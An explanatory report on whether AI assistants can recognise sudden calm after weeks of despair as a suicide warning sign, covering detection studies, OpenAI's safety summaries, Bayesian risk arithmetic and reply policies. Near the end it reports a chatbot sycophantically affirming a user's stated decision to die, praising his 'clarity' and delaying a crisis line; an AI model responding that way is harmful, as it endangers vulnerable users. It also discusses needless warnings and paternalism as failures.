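The 2026 scores are also uncertain. The training data came from 30 Reddit users and the test data from ten, so one unusual person could noticeably change a team's result. Hwang and colleagues, who scored 0.55, found that a larger model did worse than a smaller one, probably because it had only about 500 training samples. These three teams avoided commercial services to keep the posts confidential, so the strongest chat models might do better than the published scores suggest.

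### A switch towards calm

The competition scores combine switches in both directions, so they don't measure how often a program detects a sudden improvement. The best clue comes from the TalkLife study, whose program was most likely to flag a switch when a post expressed joy or optimism. Those flags were usually correct, but the program missed most switches without those emotions. TalkLife users mostly write about their troubles, so the program had learned to treat sadness as normal and cheerfulness as a change.

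The program had learned a baseline for TalkLife users as a whole and often didn't account for the individual's own. It wrongly flagged friendly posts wishing everyone a good night. A program that looks for exclamation marks and delight might notice a cheerful message after weeks of despair, but it could miss a quiet one such as "I feel at peace now, everything is sorted." Clinicians describe the relief that follows a decision as quiet.

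In another part of the 2026 competition, programs had to identify the kind of mood in each post, using 16 healthy states and 16 unhealthy ones. Calm and joy are classed as healthy, while apathy, blunted feeling and mania are classed as unhealthy. A program that could reliably separate these states would help to show whether a user who seems better is recovering or has become numb or manic.

Ziaei Bideh and colleagues won this part with an average F1 of 0.44, and their system was worse at identifying healthy states (0.39) than unhealthy ones (0.50). One of their models also listed 555 states in the posts where the experts had marked 292. The scheme has no category for calm that follows a decision to die, so such calm would probably count as healthy unless something else in the post revealed the danger.

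The 2022 competition also tested whether detecting mood changes helps to judge suicide risk. Clinical psychologists rated each user's risk from their posts on a suicide-support forum, and teams tried to predict the ratings. Two teams submitted versions that used their predicted mood changes, and neither gained much. However, the top-scoring team had concentrated on posts labelled as mood changes. The test included only 32 rated people, so this is weak evidence either way. The psychologists also often disagreed, and their ratings were opinions rather than records of who later attempted or died by suicide.

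### Training a model to use the history

General language models often judge a post mainly by its own words, even when they have the earlier posts. *LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that tries to correct this. It separates the current post from the history, numbers the earlier posts by how far back they are, and never includes later ones. Training starts with short counselling dialogues, moves on to social-media threads about rumours, and ends with long TalkLife timelines in which changes are rare. Part of the training rewards the model for predicting the label from the history alone.

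Ali and colleagues compared five models before and after this training, on five datasets and with zero, one or three worked examples in the prompt. Scores rose in 72 of the 75 comparisons. To test whether a trained model was using the order of events, they shuffled the earlier posts and inserted the resulting internal signals into an otherwise normal run. This harmed the trained model's predictions much more than the original model's.

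But the scores were low. The best macro F1 was 0.38 on TalkLife and 0.40 on Reddit, which the models had not seen in training. These scores appear to count "no change" as a third label, so they are not comparable with the 0.60 from the competition. In the 2022 TalkLife study, a program that always answered "no change" scored 0.31 on a three-label version of the measure, and the best specialised program scored 0.58. The two studies divided the data differently, but LiFT seems to have made general models better at using history, and they still seem to do worse than a small program built for the task. Ali and colleagues have not tested LiFT in real use.

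### Forum posts and private chats

Results from Reddit and TalkLife may not carry over to private chats. People write forum posts for an audience, so some will exaggerate or hold back. In a chat, the assistant's replies affect what the user writes next. A user may sound brighter because the assistant has just been encouraging, or to deflect an unwelcome question. But an assistant can ask what has changed, which a program reading old posts cannot do.

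The researchers also selected timelines that suited the task. For much of the Reddit data, they looked for two-month periods with 10 to 125 posts, 17% to 82% of them in mental health forums, and then picked good examples by hand. A chat history may instead contain four sad evenings among 200 requests for recipes and spreadsheet help, and a program could easily classify the practical tone of those requests as a better mood.

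The most serious limit concerns people who hide how they feel. Tsakalidis and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusions about such people from the results. Annotators labelled the mood that people expressed, so they would have counted a convincing show of recovery as a real switch. The data therefore cannot show whether a program would recognise feigned improvement.

### What a chat model retains

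A program in these studies receives the whole timeline, but a chat model may not. The chat model retains nothing between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the service gives the model the text it bases its reply on, called its context. The context normally includes the current conversation, so the model can compare three weeks of despairing messages with the peaceful one if they are all in the same chat.

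A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. LiFT's procedure drops the oldest posts first, and a chat service that did the same would lose the start of a user's bad weeks, perhaps including the only mention of a past suicide attempt. Even text that fits may have little influence. Ali and colleagues note that irrelevant material easily throws off models reading long texts, and that these models tend to give more weight to recent material. The model also can't tell whether two messages are an hour or a week apart unless the service includes timestamps.

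Separate chats are a bigger obstacle. Some services offer long-term memory, which saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations if the user allows it. But a memory meant for personalisation might record that the user plays the guitar and not that they spent last Tuesday evening in despair. If the user then opens a new chat and writes "I feel at peace now", the model has no record of their earlier mood to compare this with. The same is true if they switch to another company's assistant.

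### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to address the problem of separate chats. If the despairing user tells ChatGPT on Monday that they have been thinking about suicide, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a short, factual note about what they disclosed. It writes these notes only in rare, high-risk situations. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include, and how long the model should consider it.

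The service keeps the note for "a limited time", but OpenAI does not say how long. If the user opens a new chat on Wednesday, ChatGPT uses the note only if relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting something safer. The notes are separate from long-term memory and cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

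OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Type of risk | Increase in safe responses within one long conversation | Increase across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The figures for separate conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

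These results are encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the starting levels. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven in ten responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave only one in ten. The average accuracy score is also hard to interpret, because most notes may contain a trivial slip, or about one in six may have received the lowest score while the rest were perfect. The second would be much worse, because a note that recorded a passing thought as a plan could mislead the model in every chat that used it.

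OpenAI also published no false-alarm rate. In everyday conversations, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is good news for most users, but false alarms are most likely for people who have recovered from a recent crisis, and an average over everyday chats could easily hide their experience.

OpenAI also did not report any test of sudden improvement. Its examples involve a request that looks harmless until the model knows about earlier distress. "I feel at peace now" contains no request, so the model has nothing to refuse. The model might not even use the note. If the system judges relevance mainly from the new message, a peaceful one will seem to raise no safety concern, even though the earlier despair could make it worrying.

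A note could help with sudden improvement if it recorded the person's baseline. With a note such as "Wrote in despair on most evenings from 3 to 24 May, felt like a burden, mentioned no plan", a model could recognise a sudden change and ask a sensible question about it. The note "User is at risk of suicide" would make the model cautious without showing it what had changed.

### The cost of remembering

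In 2022, Tsakalidis and colleagues carefully protected the posts used in their competition, even though most were already public. Teams had to sign a data agreement and work on a remote system with no internet access, where they could not download, print or copy out the text. When a technical fault stopped several teams from working shortly before the deadline, the organisers released the data outside that system, still under the agreement. If a small research project had to relax its safeguards, a service with hundreds of millions of users can hardly promise that its notes will never leak.

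A safety summary is also more revealing than the messages behind it, because an intruder or a relative who shares the account can read in two lines what would otherwise take a search through months of chat. People who turned to AI because they were afraid to tell a professional may say less if they learn that the service keeps notes on their distress, and the model would then have less history to compare with a sudden improvement. Keeping notes only briefly reduces these risks, but makes it more likely that the model will have no baseline when the user suddenly seems calm.

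A remembered crisis can also affect unrelated conversations. Suppose the user recovers, buys a flat two months later and asks for help writing a will. Many new homeowners do this, but with the old note in its context, the assistant might respond with a helpline number. Hwang and colleagues warn that false positives can lead to unnecessary intervention. Here the user would also learn that being honest about the crisis had changed how the assistant treated them, and might be less honest next time.

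Comparing each message with the user's recent messages would reduce this problem. After two months of ordinary chats, a cheerful message is no longer a sudden change. The old crisis is still a risk factor, and would matter again if the despair returned, but it isn't a reason to question every good mood.

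## How should the change be weighed against the history, and how many alarms would be false?

Anyone who reads "I feel at peace now" after three weeks of despair has to combine what they already knew with what the message adds. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the correct way to do this. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't:

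posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the user will die by suicide in the coming week, judged from everything known before the brighter message, including the weeks of despair, any past attempt and any recent hospital stay. The likelihood ratio compares how often people brighten before a suicide with how often they brighten otherwise. It measures how much the message should change the prior odds. The posterior odds are the updated odds.

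### The three versions in numbers

Suppose that the despairing user's risk of dying by suicide in any week is 1 in 10,000, or about 0.5% a year. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses that yearly rate for people who have left a psychiatric hospital, and it is about 50 times the paper's rate for the general population. Suppose also that an upswing comes in the week before 20% of suicides, and that 10% of other distressed people have one in any week. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the risk after an upswing is about 1 in 5,000.

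The 20% lies between the Korean and Dutch estimates of how often people brighten before a suicide. The 10% is a guess, because nobody has measured the actual figure. A higher figure could cancel or reverse the increase in risk.

An upswing also means different things depending on what comes with it. The table divides the same upswings into three kinds, again with invented figures.

| What the assistant sees | Before suicides | Among other distressed people | Likelihood ratio | Risk in the coming week |
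|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upswing with a credible cause (version A) | 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Upswing with gifts and goodbyes (version B) | 4% | 0.1% | 40 | 1 in 250 |
| Upswing with neither | 14% | 3.9% | 3.6 | 1 in 2,800 |
| All upswings | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |

In version A, the user is safer than before the message, because new treatments and good nights' sleep are more common among people recovering than among people about to die. This holds only if the cause is credible. If people hiding a plan invented such causes often enough to raise the 2% figure to 6%, the ratio would be 1 and the explanation would offer no reassurance.

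If the average ratio is 2 and a credible cause lowers it, the ratio for the remaining upswings must be above 2. An unexplained upswing is therefore somewhat more worrying than the average one. But many people who are recovering never say why they feel better, so 1 in 2,800 is still a small risk.

The prior is different in Version C, where the user has spent three weeks asking about a house move. As far as anyone can tell, this user has the general population's risk, about 1 in 500,000 in a given week. Even a likelihood ratio of 2 would only raise that to 1 in 250,000.

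One fact in the history can matter more than the change in mood. If the despairing user had left a psychiatric hospital within the past week, their risk would be about 1 in 1,700 based on the pooled rates given earlier. That is nearly six times the starting figure in the example, while the upswing only doubles that figure. This is a strong argument for carrying safety-relevant facts between chats, as OpenAI now does in rare cases. A model that had lost all record of the despair would start with version C's prior, which is 50 times too low.

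### Several signs at once

The three signs in Version B are calm, gifts and goodbyes. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the signs are independent both among people who will die and among those who will not, meaning that within each group, one sign makes the others no more likely. But a single decision to die could produce all three, so once an assistant has seen the goodbyes, the gifts may add little evidence.

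Bagge and colleagues' study of suicide attempts shows how large the error can be. They calculated an odds ratio for each sign separately, then recalculated the ratios in a joint model of nine signs that accounts for their overlap.

| Sign in the six hours before an attempt | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Talking or writing about suicide or death | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Drinking alcohol | 5.2 | 3.0 |
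| A distressing event involving another person | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| All three, multiplied | 163 | 23 |

Multiplying the signs' separate odds ratios would overstate the evidence about sevenfold, because the signs overlap. People who feel hopeless, for example, usually feel trapped as well. Some signs added nothing once the researchers accounted for related ones. The odds ratio for hopelessness fell from 2.0 alone to 1.1 alongside other painful thoughts, and the ratio for feeling trapped fell from 2.2 to 0.9.

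Preparing one's affairs was the exception, with an odds ratio of 32 when analyzed alone and 36 in the joint model. But the figure of 32 could easily have been much lower. It implies that 32 patients had made preparations only on the day of the attempt and one had done so only on the day before. If a second patient had prepared only on the day before, the odds ratio would have been 16.

An odds ratio from such a comparison also can't be used directly in Bayes' rule, which requires a likelihood ratio. In the same data, 10.0% of patients had prepared their affairs before the attempt and 1.2% on the previous day, a ratio of about 9. The ratio for a chat user could be higher, because the comparison group was the same high-risk people one day earlier, and few other distressed people would be making such preparations. It could also be lower, because an assistant often cannot tell why someone is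 giving things away.

For these reasons, the first table gives version B one ratio for the whole combination. Multiplying 3.6 for unexplained calm by, say, 9 for the gifts and 5 for the goodbyes would give 162, four times the ratio in the table. The prior already accounts for the weeks of despair, so an assistant that also treated them as a reason to read the calm message as a warning sign would count them twice.

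### A million users a week

A large service would see a great many cases with a risk of 1 in 5,000, though that risk may sound high enough to act on. The earlier estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that these figures could change substantially as its methods improve. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used the same data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

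If one million distressed users each had the 1 in 10,000 weekly risk from the example, about 100 of them would die by suicide in the coming week. This is an illustration, not an estimate of real deaths among ChatGPT users. The table shows what would happen if a service raised an alarm under different rules.

| Rule | Alarms in a week | Deaths among the people flagged, out of 100 | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
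| Any calm after despair | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Calm after despair without a credible cause | 40,000 | 18 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Calm after despair with gifts and goodbyes | 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 250 |
| Any calm after despair, found by an imperfect detector | 63,000 | 9 | 1 in 7,000 |

The simplest rule would raise almost 5,000 false alarms for every true one and still miss 80 of the 100 deaths. Someone who stayed depressed all year would trigger about five alarms. Ignoring upswings with a credible cause would remove 60% of the alarms but only two of the 20 true ones, so it is worth finding out why a person feels better. Waiting for gifts and goodbyes would produce far fewer false alarms but miss 96 of the 100 deaths.

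The last row assumes that the service detects upswings as well as the best team in the 2022 competition detected switches, with 31% recall and 49% precision. The service would flag about 31,000 real upswings and 32,000 people whose mood had not lifted. Of the nine deaths among flagged people, six would follow a real upswing and three would be among those flagged by mistake. Real performance would probably be worse, because precision falls when the thing being detected is rarer, and upswings are probably rarer in ordinary chats than switches were in the competition data.

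OpenAI makes the same point with the analogy of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that rate, a test that caught 99% of cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy people would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one, and no known warning sign of suicide is nearly that accurate.

Counting only deaths understates the rule's accuracy, because an alarm might also precede an attempt that the person would survive. Spittal and colleagues use a rate of 6.5% a year for hospital-treated self-harm after psychiatric discharge, 13 times their rate for suicide. Even if the same multiple applied here, and people brightened before self-harm as often as before suicide, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

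### How well suicide prediction works in general

Researchers have tried to predict suicide with far more information than a chat provides. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning programs, most of which used health records. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Overall, positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, was low.

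| Outcome, in studies that followed groups over time | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 46% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Either | 46% | 6.5 | 9% |

The programs missed more than half of the people who died by suicide, and about 94 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide. Studies that compared selected cases with selected controls reported that programs identified 82% of people who self-harmed, but that design tends to exaggerate accuracy.

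Even 6% is too high for an assistant judging risk over the next few days. Spittal and colleagues calculated it from yearly rates, and when a study reported several time periods, they used the longest. Fewer people die in a week than in a year, so an alarm about the coming week is more often false. If a program with a likelihood ratio of 10 flagged one of the distressed users in the example, that user's risk for the week would be only about 1 in 1,000.

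Spittal and colleagues conclude that these programs are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. Most of that treatment would go to people who did not need it, and the programs would class most of the patients who later died as low risk. Spittal and colleagues would instead offer every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs, help with problems that can be changed, and aftercare that has been shown to work.

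*Beyond risk*, also from 2025, applies a similar argument to hospital admission. It calls admission based on predicted risk "inappropriate, unfeasible, and potentially harmful", citing evidence that a hospital stay may make suicide attempts more likely for some patients. It proposes agreeing on goals with the patient instead, such as managing distress and rebuilding trust. It also cites a meta-analysis in which a single targeted session, usually including a safety plan, was linked to about 30% fewer later attempts.

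Other researchers think this view is too pessimistic. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models. Only 14 had been tested on new data, but in those tests the typical model gave a higher risk score to a person who self-harmed or died by suicide than to one who did not about 81% of the time, which is comparable to models in heart and lung medicine. They identified five models with good results but judged nearly all the research to be at high risk of bias.

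The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Both include a model that predicts suicide in the 90 days after a mental health appointment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues praise it, and Spittal and colleagues list it with a likelihood ratio of 11 and a positive predictive value of 0.3%. Because suicide is so rare, a model can rank people well by risk even though nearly everyone near the top of the ranking survives.

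Whether 0.3% is useful depends on what happens to the people flagged. It is far too low to justify locking someone in a ward, but might be enough to justify a phone call. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective if a test caught at least 17% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other people. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the test had to catch at least 36% of cases.

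### When is it worth acting?

The probability at which an action becomes worthwhile can be calculated from its benefits and costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of acting when it is, and C the cost of acting when it is not. Acting brings the benefit with probability p and the cost with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

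p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 50% chance that it is true. The threshold falls to 1% if the good is 99 times as large as the harm.

To compare asking a gentle question with alerting a relative, suppose that a needless question does 1 unit of harm by annoying the user, and that preventing a death does a million units of good. Suppose also that asking prevents a death in one true case in 50, and alerting a relative in one in ten. A false alert might do 1,000 units of harm, because it frightens the relative, exposes something private and may stop the user from ever confiding again. These figures are invented too, and the values assigned to each outcome are a moral judgement that no study can settle.

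| | Gentle question | Alert to a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (C) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Benefit in a true case (B) | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Threshold | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 100 |

In a true case, an alert does five times as much good as a question, but its threshold is about 200 times as high because a false alert does so much more harm than an unneeded question. The peaceful message with no cause or farewell, at 1 in 2,800, and version B, at 1 in 250, both easily justify a question but fall far short of justifying an alert. Version A falls just below the threshold for a question, so a warm reply would be enough, and version C falls far below it.

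The totals for the million users give the same result. Asking all 100,000 people who brightened would impose a burden of about 100,000 units and bring a benefit of 400,000, equivalent to preventing one death every two or three weeks. Alerting a relative of each would bring a benefit of 2 million units but impose a burden of about 100 million. The case for asking is stronger if the question also helps people who are thinking about suicide but would not have died that week, which the calculation leaves out.

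This argument works only while asking does little harm. If an assistant asked after every cheerful message, or asked in a way that felt like an accusation, the harm of asking, C, might rise to 10 units. The threshold would then be about 1 in 2,000, and the peaceful message with no cause would no longer justify a question. OpenAI's stated aim of avoiding overreaction in ordinary conversations amounts to keeping C low.

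The formula also works only if p is a real probability, not just a ranking. A model is well calibrated if, among people it gives a 1% risk, about 1% have the outcome. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models. One of the better models for predicting suicide overestimated the risk of its highest-ranked patients by a factor of two to four, so a patient's estimated risk could exceed a threshold when their actual risk did not. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also argue that researchers should choose thresholds in advance by weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed case. They found two studies that had instead used the models' results to guide the choice.

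People will disagree about those harms. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable.

Human review can reduce false alerts. Before OpenAI notifies a trusted contact, ChatGPT tells the user that it may do so, and trained reviewers look at the case, ideally within an hour. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may still not reflect the person's experience. The number of reviewers also limits how many cases a service can refer. At ten minutes each, 100,000 cases a week would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, and OpenAI describes its team as small. Calm after despair is therefore a poor trigger for review unless there is other evidence of danger.

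A high threshold for alerts also means missed cases. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found alerts meant to protect suicidal teenagers had not reached their parents. A failure like this can come from a threshold set too high, poor detection or a technical fault, and accepting more false alarms would help only with the first.

Asking a question has another advantage over sending an alert, because the answer changes the probability. The user in version B, at 1 in 250, would cross the alert threshold of 1 in 100 after any answer at least two and a half times as common among people about to die as among others. The user who sent only the peaceful message would cross it only after an answer about 28 times as common, such as naming the day they planned to die. If that user instead said that they had finally slept and were seeing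 their sister on Saturday, the risk would fall.

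## What should an assistant say and do when it cannot tell?

When a user who has been in despair for three weeks writes "I feel at peace now, everything is sorted", the assistant has to reply before it can know whether the improvement will last. Its reply will affect what the user says next. It could welcome the improvement and move on, treat it as a warning sign, or welcome it and ask about it.

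### Three policies

One reason to simply welcome the improvement is that most people who improve are recovering. If someone reports their first good evening in a month and the assistant responds by asking about suicide, they may feel that it sees them only as a patient. They may keep the next good news to themselves, so the assistant hears only about the bad nights. Adults are also entitled to say they feel better without proving it.

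The case for treating the improvement as a warning is that a death can't be undone, while an unneeded helpline number takes a few seconds to read. The assistant can't check on the user tomorrow. If the user has decided to die, this may be their last message, and a gentle hint may not be enough. Rufino and colleagues found that the patients who improved fastest were the most likely to die by suicide, which gives this policy some support.

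Asking makes sense because the user has the information the assistant lacks. "What's changed?" is a natural question to ask anyone with good news. The assistant would add a direct question about suicide only when the history includes a reason to, such as a past attempt, talk of being a burden, or goodbyes.

The table shows how an assistant might reply under each policy. The last row covers the hardest case, where the user gives no reason for feeling calm and hasn't said any goodbyes.

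| | Welcome and move on | Treat as a warning | Welcome and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: new treatment, better sleep | "A full night's sleep at last! I'm so pleased." | "Feeling better suddenly can be a sign of danger. Please call a helpline tonight." | "A full night's sleep at last! How are you finding the new treatment?" |
| Version B: gifts and goodbyes | "I'm glad you've found some peace." | "I think you may be about to end your life. Please call a helpline now." | "You sound calmer, but you've been giving things away and saying goodbye. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" |
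| Version C: house move | "Well done! Enjoy the new place." | The same as the welcome, unless the model reacts to the words alone | "Well done! Is anything left to do before moving day?" |
| Despair, then unexplained calm | "That's lovely to hear. Enjoy your evening." | "Sudden calm worries me. Please call a helpline tonight." | "I'm glad tonight feels easier. The last three weeks sounded awful. What's changed? And have you had any thoughts of killing yourself?" |

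In version A, the warning is a poor response to recovery. The user tried a treatment, slept and told someone about it, only to receive a warning. The asking policy works better here because it doesn't require a question about suicide every time. The user has already explained the change, so the assistant can show interest in the explanation.

In version B, the welcome is dangerous because the assistant may be congratulating someone on a decision to die. The warning is much better, but it assumes the user is suicidal. A user who is emptying a flat to move abroad will be annoyed, and a user who does plan to die gets an instruction when they might have wanted to talk. A direct question allows for both possibilities.

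Because this user's calm is unexplained, the assistant should ask what has changed and ask about suicide in the same message. Leaving the question about suicide for the next message would be gentler, but the user might not write again. This user has also said that their family would manage better without them, which is reason enough to ask now.

A "no" is only partly reassuring. Suppose half of the people who are about to kill themselves would deny it, and nearly everyone else would truthfully say no. A denial would then halve the risk, from the earlier illustrative figure of 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 5,600. The assistant should accept the answer, say that the user can come back to the subject at any time, and return to the good news. Asking again five minutes later would add little information and would irritate the user.

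If the user answers "yes", the assistant should keep talking, ask whether they are safe right now, give a crisis line number, and encourage them to have someone with them in person. If the user may act soon, the assistant should urge them to call emergency services.

### What the companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that when a human life is at risk, Anthropic's Claude models should always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business running the service has restricted what Claude may discuss. A reply that only welcomes the improvement in version B would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

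But they also warn against training Claude to "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They fear that a model trained this way would come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the user. They list needless warnings and a preachy tone as failures, and want Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

One suggested test is to imagine two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI and the other about preachy, paternalistic AI. When a user becomes calm without explanation, the first reporter would have a story if the assistant only congratulated the user and the user later died, and the second would have one if the user was recovering and the assistant only gave a helpline number.

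OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, including the 988 crisis line in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. For teenagers at imminent risk, OpenAI wants the model to urge contact with emergency services or crisis resources. The peaceful message expresses no suicidal intent, so the assistant has to rely instead on OpenAI's broader aim of connecting warning signs across a conversation without overreacting.

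The policy of asking is closest to what Anthropic checks for in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those checks include whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

*Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that asking about suicide once does no harm, despite a common worry that the question could plant the idea. The paper also cites two studies of repeated questions, including a randomised trial in people with borderline personality disorder, and neither found harm.

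Chen and colleagues then tested the effect of asking frequently. They recruited 83 outpatients in China, mostly teenagers and young adults, who had mood disorders and recent suicidal thoughts. Three times a day, for two or four weeks, participants answered questions on their phones about whether they wanted to die or end their life at that moment. Over 3,105 completed surveys, suicidal thoughts became slightly less severe as the number of surveys grew.

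That doesn't show that the questions helped, because there was no comparison group, everyone made a safety plan at the start, and researchers contacted anyone who reported strong suicidal thoughts, usually within 15 minutes. The study also excluded people who needed immediate intensive care. The result does make serious harm to the average patient unlikely, although the effect varied from person to person. One patient said the questionnaires made them dwell on negative emotions, and two felt monitored.

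In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) looked at what happens when a person follows up on survey answers. They surveyed American adults with recent suicidal thoughts three times a day for 30 days, and 94 of them later described the experience. If a participant rated a wish to die or thoughts of taking their life at 3 or more out of 5, the team tried to phone within 12 hours to assess the risk. The team completed 78 check-ins with 33 people.

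About 68% of those who rated the effect of a check-in believed it had eased their suicidal thinking at least a little. The measured effect was much smaller. When suicidal thoughts had been stronger than usual, the next score averaged 4.95 after a check-in and 5.22 without one, on a scale from 4 to 20. People may have remembered the calls as more helpful than they were, or the relief may have faded before the next survey.

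When participants had been happier than usual, however, their next happiness score averaged lower after a check-in (3.92) than without one (4.63), on a scale from 2 to 10. This is the closest the evidence comes to supporting the fear that a question can spoil a good evening. But the team phoned only people who had reported fairly strong suicidal thoughts, so these participants may have been heading for a worse day anyway. A full risk assessment by phone is also far more intrusive than one question in a chat.

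### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Knorr and Ammerman's findings on concealment are more troubling. Of the 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 59 had considered hiding or understating them, and 48 had done so at least once. These people had volunteered for a study of suicidal thoughts, and the researchers had told them in detail what would happen if they reported any.

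Among those who had considered it, at least seven in ten didn't want the team to contact them. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared being forced into hospital. These fears changed people's answers, even though none of the 78 check-ins led to either outcome.

Participants who had completed two or more check-ins were the most likely to understate their suicidal thoughts (65%). Perhaps they had learned from the calls that honest answers had consequences. But people who were suicidal more often also had more opportunities to understate it, so the calls may not be the cause. When asked what would have made honesty easier, 23 of the 43 people who gave a usable answer wanted the team to drop some safety procedure or make it optional, while three said that knowing the team would check in made them more comfortable.

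The 59% figure is the share of participants who hid suicidal thoughts in at least one of up to 90 surveys, so it doesn't mean that 59% of denials are false.

### From researchers to software

The evidence on asking applies to an assistant better than we might expect, because participants in both studies answered the routine questions in a phone app. If people can answer these questions three times a day without obvious harm, one question from an assistant is unlikely to plant the idea of suicide.

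But a survey arrives regardless of the participant's mood, so it doesn't imply anything about them. An assistant would ask because the user had just said they felt better, which can easily sound like an accusation. The participants had also agreed to the questions in advance, and neither study tested a question prompted by sudden improvement.

An assistant can reduce this problem by explaining why it is asking: "I'm asking because of what you told me last week, not because there's anything wrong with feeling better." This is also more honest than pretending to be just curious.

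The findings on concealment probably apply to AI assistants too, because participants mainly feared what would happen after they answered. Some people choose AI because they fear the consequences of telling a professional. They may answer an assistant candidly if it won't share the answer, but become as guarded as the participants if the answer can trigger an alert.

The assistant must be truthful about what the user's answer will lead to. Askell and colleagues want honesty to be close to an absolute rule for Claude. There is also a practical reason, since a user who discovers that "this stays between us" was false is unlikely to confide again.

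### When a model praises the calm

An assistant that welcomes an improvement can end up endorsing a decision to die. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera report on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate who died by suicide in July 2025, in *You're not rushing. You're just ready*. CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of his chats with ChatGPT from his last hours, and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages.

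Shamblin told ChatGPT that he was going to kill himself that night. In one reply, it described "a mind that's already made peace" and called this "clarity", not fear. It occasionally suggested that he could change his mind, but it mostly affirmed what he said. It first gave him a crisis line number after about four and a half hours.

Shamblin had stated his intention openly and repeatedly, so the model didn't need to interpret his tone or remember his history to know it. The model still praised his resolve, and a better detector of sudden improvement would not have prevented that.

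Shamblin's parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his isolation by encouraging him to ignore his family, and that it "goaded" him into suicide. OpenAI told CNN that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings. It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

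OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that a California court has combined multiple mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. It asks people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. The parents' claims about what caused their son's death remain allegations, but CNN quotes the replies from the transcript.

Former OpenAI employees and other critics told CNN that the company had long known its models could be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with whatever a user says. Sycophancy is particularly dangerous when someone is calm about dying, because the model responds with the same calm. It might answer "I feel at peace now" with "You've earned that peace", which is harmless in version A but terrible in version B.

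An assistant can welcome the cause of the improvement rather than the calm itself. It can safely say "I'm glad you slept," because sleep is good for the user whatever else is true, but it needs to know what the user has made peace with before saying "I'm glad you've made your peace."

The parents want the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide comes up. That would have stopped the praise. But it would also cut off a user who wrote, "I was suicidal last week and I'm feeling better," and leave people alone just as they disclosed that they were in danger. In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic instead says Claude should remain supportive and encourage the user to seek human help.

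### Helpline numbers and crisis banners

A service can also offer help outside the model's reply. On Claude.ai, a small AI model called a classifier scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for stories centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained person by phone, text or chat. The helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries.

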